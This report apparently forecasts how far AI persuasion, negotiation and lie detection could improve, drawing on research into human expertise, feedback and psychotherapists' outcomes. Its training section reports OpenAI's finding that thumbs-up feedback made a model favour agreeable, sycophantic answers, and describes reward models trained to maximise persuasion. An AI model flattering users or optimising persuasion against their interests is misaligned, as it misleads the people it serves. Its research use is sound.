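# Forecasting AI Persuasion and Lie Detection from the Study of Human Interpersonal Expertise

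## The forecasting question and the measures it needs

Interpersonal expertise is skill at tasks whose result depends on what another person thinks or does, such as winning over a voter, treating a patient, agreeing a price or judging whether a suspect is lying. Psychologists have spent decades studying people who do such work for a living, and have found that many of them improve little with experience unless they get quick and accurate feedback, meaning information about the results of their actions or judgements. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that in writing they already do this better than human experts. The research on people can be used to help forecast how much better the models could become, and how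 fast. If human social skill grows only under certain conditions of practice and feedback, what does that predict for AI?

Forecasters facing something new, with only a short record, often start by looking at how a group of similar older cases turned out, which they call a reference class. Human professions are an obvious candidate for AI persuasion and lie detection. Chatbots that can argue with a stranger are a few years old, whereas therapists, negotiators and police interviewers have left long records. Humans and machines also face the same gaps in feedback, since neither can learn from an opinion that a listener keeps private or a lie that nobody uncovers. If people failed to improve because they didn't find out whether they were right, a faster learner would meet the same obstacle.

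The reason for doubt is that a language model can learn from far more conversations than a person has in a career. It learns first from text written by millions of people, then from data that its developer pools across many conversations. The professional fundraisers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their working lives, and what one fundraiser learned stayed with that person unless colleagues picked it up. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a developer that keeps the records can train a single model on a large share of those conversations.

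Pooling feedback from many conversations reduces random noise but doesn't correct a consistent bias. One person may never see a pattern when each conversation gives only a faint, noisy hint of what worked, while an average over a million conversations shows it clearly. But if the hints all err in the same direction, for example because customers praise flattery, more conversations only increase confidence in the wrong lesson. The forecast therefore depends on the kind of feedback a task offers, which differs a good deal from one social skill to another.

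### Four abilities

Discussions of AI influence often run together four abilities: changing what people say they think, changing what they do, negotiating, and detecting lies.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they rely on people's answers to questions. Burtell and Woodside cite a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his co-authors, in which an opinion is the answer a person usually gives to a specific question and an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Much current research uses "attitude" for what Hovland would have called an opinion. A persuader changes stated opinions when people report more agreement than they otherwise would have. Experimenters can measure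 this within minutes, as soon as participants answer the question again. Finding out whether the change lasts takes much longer, and Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later to check.

Success in changing behaviour means that someone signs, gives, buys or votes. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a £1 bonus after the conversation and recorded how much of it each one gave to the charity Save the Children. Such a result is as quick to collect as a rating and harder to fake out of politeness. Outside experiments, the delay before the result is known varies widely. A fundraiser sees the donation form at once, whereas a canvasser who argues for a candidate has to wait for election day and never learns how any one listener voted, because the ballot is secret. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports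 that AI's effects on opinions and on actions were uncorrelated, so each needs its own score.

Negotiation adds a counterpart who wants something too. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of bargaining tests for language models, defines it as an interactive search for an agreement that all parties prefer to walking away. It scores a deal against each side's best alternative if the talks fail. Say a seller has another offer of £8,000 for a car, and the buyer could get an equally good car elsewhere for £10,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the £2,000 gap is the total pie. At £9,500 the seller gains £1,500 over the other offer and the buyer saves £500, so the seller has taken 75% of the pie. In symbols, if party *i* values the deal at *u<sub>i</sub>* and walking away at *b<sub>i</sub>*, its surplus is *s<sub>i</sub>* = *u<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*, the pie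 is *P* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>, and its share is *s<sub>i</sub>*/*P*. When price is the only issue, skill can only change the shares. If the two also have to settle a delivery date, which matters greatly to the buyer and hardly at all to the seller, they can enlarge the pie by agreeing to the buyer's preferred date in return for a higher price.

Negotiators know what price they agreed on, but seldom whether it was a good one. *What do people value when they negotiate?* points out that outside a classroom, people rarely learn the best deal the other side would have accepted, or what their peers would have got in the same position. Often their only feedback is a feeling of success, which can be a poor guide to the financial result, since a negotiator who aims higher may get more and be less satisfied with it. In a classroom exercise or a simulated negotiation between two AI systems,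 the designer sets both sides' alternatives in advance, so the result can be scored exactly as soon as the talks end.

Lie detection is judging whether a statement is honest. A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false and means the listener to accept, so a witness who misremembers the colour of a car is wrong but not lying. The judge succeeds when the verdict matches the ground truth, which is independent knowledge of whether the statement was honest. In an experiment, the researcher can reveal the ground truth immediately. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) summarises earlier research showing that in ordinary life people typically discover a lie long after hearing it, through other people's reports, physical evidence or a confession. Many lies are never discovered, and the people who believed them go on thinking they judged correctly.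 Someone who wrongly disbelieved an honest person may never learn of the mistake either.

A persuader usually gets some reaction from the listener, though it may be misleading, while a lie detector may get no feedback. We can therefore infer little about one from a forecast for the other.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" on a scale from 0 to 100. Then 100 of them, chosen at random, have a short written chat with someone who argues for the closure. The other 100, the control group, have an equally long chat about cooking. Everyone then rates the statement again. The average rises from 45 to 57 in the first group and from 45 to 48 in the control group, perhaps because the first question had made people think about the issue. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes,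 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points (pp), rather than the 12 pp we would have estimated without a control group.

Throughout this report, a persuasive effect is the average shift in people's stated agreement on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such ratings before and after each conversation, and had their control group chat with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic. A control group that chats about something else is better than one that does nothing, because the comparison then removes any effect of the pleasant conversation itself.

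An effect of 9 pp is an average change, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone could have moved by 9 points, or a fifth of them by 45 and the rest not at all. The effect also depends on where people start, since someone at 95 has little room to rise. In the donation experiment, 1 pp is one extra penny donated from the £1 bonus, averaged over all participants.

Another measure is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "The tram carried 40,000 passengers last year" counts as one claim, whether or not it is true, but "cities ought to be pleasant" does not count. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated procedure to pick out the claims in every message and check them by web search. Claim density may be a cause of persuasion, but a persuader can raise it without persuading anybody.

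### Scoring lie detection

Researchers usually measure lie detection by the percentage of statements a judge classifies correctly. Suppose a judge reads 100 statements, half of them lies, and classifies them as follows.

| | Judged honest | Judged a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 truths | 40 | 10 |
| 50 lies | 30 | 20 |

The judge is right about 40 truths and 20 lies, or 60% of the statements. Bond and DePaulo (2006) explain in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* that guessing would score 50% on average, so the judge has beaten chance by ten points. But the judge was right about 80% of the truths and only 40% of the lies, having called 70 of the 100 statements honest. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. Because of it, a change in accuracy on lies alone reveals little about a judge's skill at telling lies from truths. A judge who simply becomes more suspicious will catch more liars and accuse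 more honest people without becoming any better at telling them apart.

The 50% benchmark also depends on the mix of lies and truths. If the same judge assessed 100 statements, only 10 of them lies, the same rates would give 72 truths and 4 lies judged correctly. That is 76%, which sounds like an improvement, but someone who called every statement honest would score 90% and never catch a liar. Of the judge's 22 accusations, 18 would fall on people telling the truth. Real settings seldom have equal numbers of lies and truths, so a laboratory score does not carry over to an airport or a job interview without adjusting for the proportion of lies there.

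All such scores assume that the researcher knows which statements were lies. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, grade how well the researcher knows this. The knowledge is clear and verifiable when the researcher can check each statement against a record, for instance when people describe a video or take part in a mock crime. It is clear but not verifiable when the researcher instructs people to lie or tell the truth and has to trust that they complied. The grade is lower when the researcher has to infer who lied, for example from a court's decision about a witness, and lowest when the inference rests on other people's impressions. The grade matters even more for AI, because researchers often use the same labels for both training and testing. A program trained on people's impressions learns to reproduce them, including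 the mistakes, and a test with the same kind of labels will count those mistakes as correct.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network. It repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The feedback is immediate and accurate because the text already contains the next word, but it is about wording. The model can learn what sellers say from a transcript of a sales call, but the transcript usually doesn't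 show whether the buyer would have paid more.

Post-training shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Developers first train the model further on examples of ideal replies written by people or other models (supervised fine-tuning). Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the developers update the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a mathematical problem, the score can come from checking the answer. Conversation often has no answer to check, so developers use a proxy signal, an easily collected measure that replaces the outcome that matters, such as clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These clicks are plentiful and quick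 to collect, but they measure whether a user liked a reply, and OpenAI acknowledged after an update that had used them that they can favour agreeable answers.

People cannot score every reply in a training run that produces millions of them, so developers collect scores for a sample and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how well a reply will score. The reward model can then score replies during reinforcement learning, or pick the most promising of several drafts before the user sees any. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a reward model for persuasion. At each turn, it predicted from the dialogue so far how far the other person's belief would move. The number of conversations was more than five times the career total of the median fundraiser in Hackenburg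 and colleagues' study. A reward model allows much more practice than a limited set of human reactions could support on its own, but it reproduces any flaws in the scores it was trained on, so one trained on thumbs-up clicks will predict clicks.

Developers can also replace the human listener with a simulated persuadee, an AI system that plays the person to be persuaded. It answers within seconds and can rate its own agreement after every message, which makes feedback almost unlimited. That rating is again a proxy signal, and its usefulness depends on how closely the simulated reactions match those of real people.

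## Theories of when practice produces skill

Psychologists who study professional judgement used to fall into two camps, one associated with Daniel Kahneman that catalogued experts' errors and one associated with Gary Klein that documented their successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe spending several years looking for the root of their disagreement and finding that they mostly agreed. Some professionals have excellent intuition and others have hardly any, and much of the difference comes from the kind of work they do.

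Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw nothing wrong with it. In another study from Klein's school of research, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through past cases with them and identified the signs they relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman had a less encouraging experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling certain of his judgments.

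Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something from memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only if the cues available to the judge are related to the outcome. The strength of that relationship is called cue validity. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but public information probably doesn't predict a share price, because traders have already acted on it. To learn the cues, the judge also needs long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Skill is possible even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose plenty of hands but their better bets pay off over time.

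The psychologist James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions in 1992 by sorting professions according to how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did not. Most of the second group have to predict what people will do or work out what is going on in their minds. Larrick and Feiler (2015) explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that much human behaviour is hard to predict because it has many causes, most of them hidden from the person judging it. This suggests that practice may do little to improve lie detection, or a persuader's guesses about what will move a particular listener.

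Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Psychotherapists get ample feedback on some short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, rare and hard to interpret. A forecast therefore has to be about a specific task. A chatbot could become very good at keeping people in a conversation, where the result is visible at once, without getting better at changing how they vote.

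Experts often can't tell which of their own judgements to trust. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so several weak clues that agree can make a person very sure. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make a forecast every day and find out by the next day whether it was right, so they can correct their confidence as well as their forecasts.

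### Kind and wicked environments

In 2001, Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects each outcome to the judgement or action that led to it. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth introduced the distinction with a story that *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells. In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for diagnosing typhoid before the usual symptoms appeared. The physician's predictions always came true because the physician felt each patient's tongue without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease.

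Hogarth and colleagues make this more precise by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases in which they later use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two sets match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager might use a test to select applicants. The two sets differ if the manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, or doesn't notice that the local university has lowered its standards and the best candidates have stopped applying. They also differ if successful applicants get excellent mentors, who improve their work and make the test look more predictive than it is.

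A larger sample may not help if it has the same systematic gap. If people who feel pressured by a chatbot leave without rating it, its developer won't learn how they felt by collecting ratings from more conversations.

### What a recruiter never sees

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, asked why people trust their judgement so much when research finds little reason to. Part of their answer is selective feedback, meaning that people usually see the results of the options they chose but not of those they turned down.

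Suppose 200 people apply for 50 jobs, and 160 of them would do the job well. The recruiter hires the 50 with the firmest handshakes, which have nothing to do with performance. On average, 40 of the 50 people hired will do the job well, as would 120 of the 150 rejected.

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hired | 40 | 10 |
| 150 rejected | 120 | 30 |

The handshake test has no validity, because 80% of the hires worked out and 80% of the rejected applicants would have done well too. But the recruiter never sees the row for rejected applicants, which has the only evidence of this, and concludes from the first row that handshakes are a good guide.

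A recruiter with real skill might choose 45 good employees out of 50. A recruiter who judges by handshake might choose only 40, but if the firm's mentors rescue five of the ten bad hires, this recruiter will also see 45 successes. Further rounds of hiring would make the second recruiter more confident but no more accurate. Einhorn and Hogarth modelled this process formally, varying the validity of the judgement and features of the task, such as how common success is and what share of candidates is chosen. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), which summarises their model, reports a wide range of conditions in which people learn to be overconfident in poor judgement.

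The recruiter could test the selection method by hiring 20 of the rejected applicants at random. About 16 would do well, the same 80% as before. But such experiments risk worse results, especially if the original method was any good. *Behavioral Decision Theory* gives the example of a waiter who guesses which customers will tip generously and serves them better. Good service may itself bring larger tips, so the guesses seem to come true. To separate the two effects, the waiter would have to give bad service to some promising customers and good service to some unpromising ones, at the risk of losing tips.

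Larrick and Feiler compare the best learning environments to a video game. A player who misjudges a jump sees the result immediately, loses almost nothing and can try again hundreds of times. People experiment too little in ordinary life, partly because they are too sure of what they know and partly because failure is embarrassing. Someone who always drives home the same way never finds out how long the other routes take. A fundraiser whose income depends on donations also has a reason to stick to a familiar pitch, whereas a chatbot's developer can assign different approaches to users at random and compare them.

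### The lens model

The limit that weak cues place on skill can be written as an equation. It comes from the lens model, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a judge who sees the world only through a set of cues, as if through a lens. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe how researchers use it. They list the cues in each case and find the weighted sum of them that best predicts the true outcome. They then find the weighted sum of the same cues that best predicts what the judge said. The accuracy of the judge is

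*r<sub>a</sub>* = *G* · *R<sub>e</sub>* · *R<sub>s</sub>* + *C* · √(1 − *R<sub>e</sub>*²) · √(1 − *R<sub>s</sub>*²)

where

- *r<sub>a</sub>* (achievement) is the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes
- *R<sub>e</sub>* (predictability) is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them, and so measures the validity of the cues taken together
- *R<sub>s</sub>* (consistency) is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them, and is high if the judge applies the same rule every time
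- *G* (matching) is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and is high if the judge gives each cue about the importance it deserves
- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgements that the two weighted sums fail to predict, and is positive if the judge picks up something real that the sums leave out.

In an example with invented numbers, an interviewer has to decide whether job applicants are lying about their past work. The interviewer listens for hesitations and vague answers, which are weakly related to lying, so *R<sub>e</sub>* = 0.3. A beginner gives the cues partly wrong weights (*G* = 0.6) and applies them inconsistently (*R<sub>s</sub>* = 0.7). With *C* = 0, achievement is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13. If practice makes both the weights and the consistency perfect, achievement rises to 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and further practice cannot improve it.

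When half the statements are lies and the interviewer judges half of all the statements to be lies, a correlation of *r<sub>a</sub>* means that the share of correct verdicts is (1 + *r<sub>a</sub>*)/2. The beginner therefore gets 56% right and the perfect judge 65%.

Suppose the interviewer starts asking about details that only someone who had done the job would know, and this raises *R<sub>e</sub>* to 0.6. The beginner's achievement doubles to 0.25, or 63% correct, without any improvement in judgement. That is almost as good as perfect use of the old cues. The ceiling also rises, to 0.60 or 80% correct. Trainers may therefore gain more by changing what interviewers ask than by giving them more practice at watching faces.

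The term *C* complicates this a little, because an interviewer who notices a useful sign missing from the researchers' list can exceed *R<sub>e</sub>*. But a complete list would have included that sign and given a higher *R<sub>e</sub>*. No judge can do better than the information in everything they can see and hear allows.

Larrick and Feiler point out that a small change in a task can greatly change how predictable it is. Analysts can estimate a reasonable price for a company's shares, but they can't reliably predict how that price will change. Competition is one reason, since every firm employs capable analysts. Similarly, American football teams judge college players much better than an amateur could, but no team consistently does so better than the others. Negotiators, and liars facing a lie detector, also have opponents who can learn. Greater skill may therefore give them less of an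 advantage than it would against opponents who don't learn.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate, even after adjustment for the predictability of their tasks. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) object in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the studies' design, so the exact averages are uncertain.

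A machine can provide consistency without learning anything new. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated that the judges' accuracy (achievement) would have risen from 0.55 to 0.64 if they had applied their own rules with perfect consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and neither had a clear advantage in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the formulas' consistency and to the ability of statistical analysis to detect weak cues that people miss. They don't think the formulas relied on strong cues that clinicians had overlooked, because people generally learn those if they get enough prompt feedback. A formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Liars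 could upset that stability by changing their stories once they know which cues the formula uses.

### When feedback does not help

Lens model studies give little support to the idea that people improve by finding out whether they were right. In the 163 learning tasks for which Karelaia and Hogarth had results from before and after practice, achievement rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Participants' use of the cues improved more when researchers told them how the cues were actually related to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling participants the outcomes helped.

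This contradicts Kahneman and Klein less than it seems to, because they require unequivocal feedback. In a task with weak cues, accurate feedback on a single case can still be weak evidence about whether the judge's rule is good. Someone who follows the best possible rule and is right 65% of the time will see it fail in 35 of every 100 cases. A learner who changes the rule after each failure will keep abandoning the right one.

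Large numbers of cases solve this problem if somebody records them and analyses them together. If a sign points to the right answer 55% of the time, it takes about 400 cases for the difference from chance to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If the sign is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 cases. That is about the career total of the median fundraiser in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but a small number for a company with millions of users.

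Feedback can also do harm. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 experimental estimates of how feedback affects performance. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put the typical person who got it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of the estimates, it made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A trainee negotiator who hears "you came last in the group" may worry about the ranking instead of the offer that went wrong.

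That cause of failure may not apply to a language model, since training adjusts the network directly and doesn't depend on how the model reacts to criticism. The finding is still a reason to check what feedback contains and what the learner does with it before counting it as an advantage.

### Deliberate practice and its critics

Larrick and Feiler explain that experience alone often stops producing improvement because once people can do a task comfortably, they do it automatically and no longer stretch themselves. Most people who drive for decades, for example, never become racing drivers. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied elite performers, argued that further progress takes deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on a specific weakness, with a coach or clear goal and immediate correction. A tennis player might spend an afternoon on one unfamiliar shot. Such practice also lets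 people learn what others have already worked out, so a medical student doesn't have to discover from scratch which symptoms matter.

Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer introduced the concept of deliberate practice in 1993. They claimed that differences in the amount of practice largely account for differences in people's ultimate performance, as quoted in Hambrick and Macnamara's *More confusion about deliberate practice*. This is a much stronger claim than saying that practice helps. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested it with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016) reports that the meta-analysis used 157 estimates from more than 11,000 people. The last column below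 converts each result into a correlation.

| Domain | Share of variance in performance that practice explained | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | less than 1% | less than 0.10 |

A figure of 26% means that if we guessed players' strength from their hours of practice, our average squared error would be 26% lower than if we guessed the average strength for everyone. In the professions, knowing the hours would hardly improve the guess. Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) reported that practice explained about 12% of the variance across all domains. Macnamara and colleagues published a correction in 2018, and Progress Focused's *Confirmation of the importance of deliberate practice in the development of excellence* (2020) gives the overall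 figure as 14%.

In a paper with Kyle Harwell, which Progress Focused summarises, Ericsson argued that the meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues used a much broader definition of deliberate practice than the original one. It counted structured activity created to improve performance, which can include a good deal of practice without a coach or immediate correction. Ericsson (2016) made a similar complaint about their later analysis of sports and pointed to two studies that it had left out. In those studies, hours of individual training with a coach correlated at 0.87 and 0.92 with whether athletes had reached a higher level of competition.

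Those correlations are very high, but they are not strong evidence for the general claim. Ericsson's statistics for the first study imply a sample of only about 30 athletes, and comparing two separate groups tends to produce a higher correlation than sampling the whole range of ability. Better athletes may also attract more coaching. Macnamara and colleagues replied in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that practice was important in sports but left most differences in performance unexplained. They also accused Ericsson of contradictions, omissions and errors.

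The two sides disagree more about chess and music than about the professions. Under Ericsson's narrow definition, few professionals do much deliberate practice, which would explain why their recorded hours predict so little. Under the broad definition, they do practise, but it makes little difference to how they compare with one another. Either way, hours of professional training are a poor basis for a forecast. Training may still have helped everyone in a profession equally, and Macnamara acknowledges that errors in measuring practice and performance probably account for some of the unexplained variance. But the order of the domains is roughly what Kahneman and Klein would predict, because games and music offer clear standards and quick correction, which many professions lack.

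### A checklist for social skills

Five conditions from this research can help predict where a person or an AI system will improve. One condition can't always make up for the lack of another. For example, no amount of feedback is enough if the cues carry no information. A delay in feedback matters less when a learner can handle many cases at once. If results take a month to arrive, a negotiator who waits for each one before trying something new gets 12 results a year, while a developer running a million conversations in parallel can learn from all of them after the first month.

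| Condition | Question to ask | Favourable example | Unfavourable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity | Do the available signs predict the outcome? | A firefighter judging whether a building will collapse | A trader predicting a share price |
| Accuracy of feedback | Does the learner find out the true result, including for options not taken? | A chess player who wins or loses | A recruiter who sees only the people hired |
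| Delay | How soon does the result arrive? | A forecast of tomorrow's rain | A therapist's judgement about a client's long-term recovery |
| Volume | How many results can the learner collect and combine? | A video game with hundreds of attempts | A decision that comes once in a career |
| Freedom to experiment | Can the learner try alternatives and compare them at an acceptable cost? | A pilot in a flight simulator | A waiter who depends on tips |

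## Outcome records and training trials of psychotherapists

Psychotherapy is a good field for testing whether feedback produces social skill, because therapists work mainly through conversation and some clinics ask patients about their symptoms at every visit. Researchers can use these reports to see whether a therapist's results improve over the years.

Older studies mostly compared experienced and inexperienced therapists at a single point in time. This can mislead if, for example, less successful therapists leave the profession, because those who remain will look as though experience had improved them. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) instead followed the same therapists over time, using a large American university counselling centre's records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. The records covered an average of 4.73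 years per therapist, and almost 18 years for one. Before each session, patients filled in the Outcome Questionnaire-45, which asks how often they have had various symptoms, arguments or trouble at work. Therapists could see the scores straight away. The centre assigned patients mainly according to which therapist had a free appointment, so experienced therapists did not systematically get the hardest cases.

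The therapy seemed to work. Patients' scores improved by an average of 17 points, or 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But therapists' results became slightly worse with experience, by 0.012 standard deviations a year (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). Goldberg and colleagues estimate that this means one fewer patient treated successfully in every 148 for each additional year of experience. Over ten years, that rate would reduce the average improvement by 0.12 standard deviations, or about an eighth.

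The decline remained after adjusting for patients' initial symptoms, length of treatment, the therapist's age and caseload size, and after removing outliers. These adjustments may not capture everything that makes a patient hard to treat. Severe distress had become more common at university counselling centres, and therapists whose cases get harder each year could get worse results without losing skill.

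Therapists differed in how their results changed over time. When Goldberg and colleagues fitted a separate trend line for each therapist, 67 of the 170 lines (39%) sloped upwards. But half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and a line through so few results can easily slope upwards by chance. The statistical model that allows for this gives a much smaller estimate of how much the trends varied between therapists. If the true trends follow a bell curve, this estimate implies that about a quarter of the therapists were improving, and that only one in forty gained more than about 0.02 standard deviations a year.

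Therapists did improve at keeping patients beyond the second session. The odds of a patient leaving before then fell by about 2% with each year of the therapist's experience. If 20% of a new therapist's patients left that early, about 17% would do so ten years later. The gain is small, but it fits the theory that people learn best from prompt, unmistakable feedback, because a therapist notices within a week or two that a patient has not come back.

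Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university's outpatient clinic. They found largely no link between experience and patients' results, whether they measured experience in days or in patients treated. They also found no link between experience and early dropout, so the improvement in dropout in the American study may not be general. They did find preliminary evidence that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to achieve the same results. Together, the two studies are good evidence that therapists' results do not improve much with experience, and weaker evidence that they get worse.

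Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists in several countries, most of whom felt they had developed professionally over their careers. They also cite research showing that therapists overestimate their own effectiveness and often fail to notice when a patient is getting worse.

A 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan, which the psychologist Daryl Chow describes in an online newsletter, found a more favourable result. It covered 45 trainees who treated 192 patients for an average of 60 sessions each, with weekly supervision based on recordings. Patients' distress fell as trainees accumulated hours of practice, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But the patients a trainee saw later benefited no more than earlier ones, and Chow concludes that the trainees had learned to help particular patients without becoming better therapists in general. Some of the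 effect may instead have come from the treatment itself, since a trainee gains hours while the patient recovers in therapy.

### An agency whose results improved

Goldberg and another group of colleagues, including Robbin Babins-Wagner, found a different pattern at a Canadian mental health agency. Like the American centre, the agency routinely collected patients' scores, according to *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, a Society of Clinical Psychology article by three of the researchers. It also reviewed the scores in supervision, and every two weeks staff could meet an outside consultant to discuss patients who were not progressing. The consultant helped them choose specific skills to practise, such as strengthening the therapeutic alliance (the working relationship between patient and therapist).

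Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Practice Make Perfect?* that outcomes improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year, or about 0.25 over seven years, in a sample of more than 5,000 patients. The seven-year gain is roughly a quarter of the average patient's improvement at the American centre. Both individual therapists and the agency as a whole improved, and hiring better therapists or losing weaker ones did not seem to explain the trend.

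We can't tell from the agency's records what caused the gain, because there was no similar agency without the programme to compare it with. Patients may have become easier to treat, or the agency may have made other changes in the same years. An agency that hires a consultant and reorganises its supervision may also have unusually committed managers. Patients might also have reported more progress once they knew that staff paid attention to their scores. Even if the programme was responsible, the agency introduced monitoring, consultation and practice together, so we can't separate their effects.

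In a second case, *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, James, Saxon and Barkham (2024) describe a service in England's National Health Service (NHS) that introduced management-led changes, then gave therapists individual feedback based on the principles of deliberate practice. They conclude that this is a feasible way to improve patients' results and narrow the differences between therapists. As in the first case, the effect of the feedback is hard to separate from the effects of the other changes.

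### Practice and supervision

*The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) compared 17 therapists who had treated 1,632 patients. Therapists who reported spending more time on improving their skills had better results, while years of experience, age and qualifications did not predict results. Researchers often cite the study as evidence for deliberate practice, but Lagerberg and colleagues point out that practice explained only 0.3% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.05). The therapists also had to estimate from memory how much they had practised.

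*Therapists' self-assessment of time spent on learning activities* (Janse, Bakker-Brehm et al., 2023) tried to replicate the finding with 40 therapists and 2,424 patients. Neither total learning time nor time spent on any of 25 specific activities predicted patients' results, though the therapists rated several activities as highly relevant to improving their skills. They may have misremembered how much they practised, or valued the wrong activities.

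Supervision has a similarly weak record. Trainees usually discuss their cases with a senior therapist, who could supply the expert correction that ordinary practice lacks. Rousmaniere and colleagues found that differences between supervisors at one agency explained less than 1% of the variance in outcomes for trainees' patients. This suggests that having a better supervisor made little difference, though supervision may still have helped if all the supervisors were equally useful. Vaz, McLeod and Nissen-Lie (2025), in *Rethinking Psychotherapy Training and Supervision*, describe research on supervision as "mixed, often disappointing", and Chow said in an interview, *Daryl Chow on Reigniting Clinical Supervision*, that the field had made no progress when measured by patients' improvement. Among 29 therapists in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, neither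 years of experience nor years of supervision correlated significantly with competence in a standard role-play.

### Randomised trials of training

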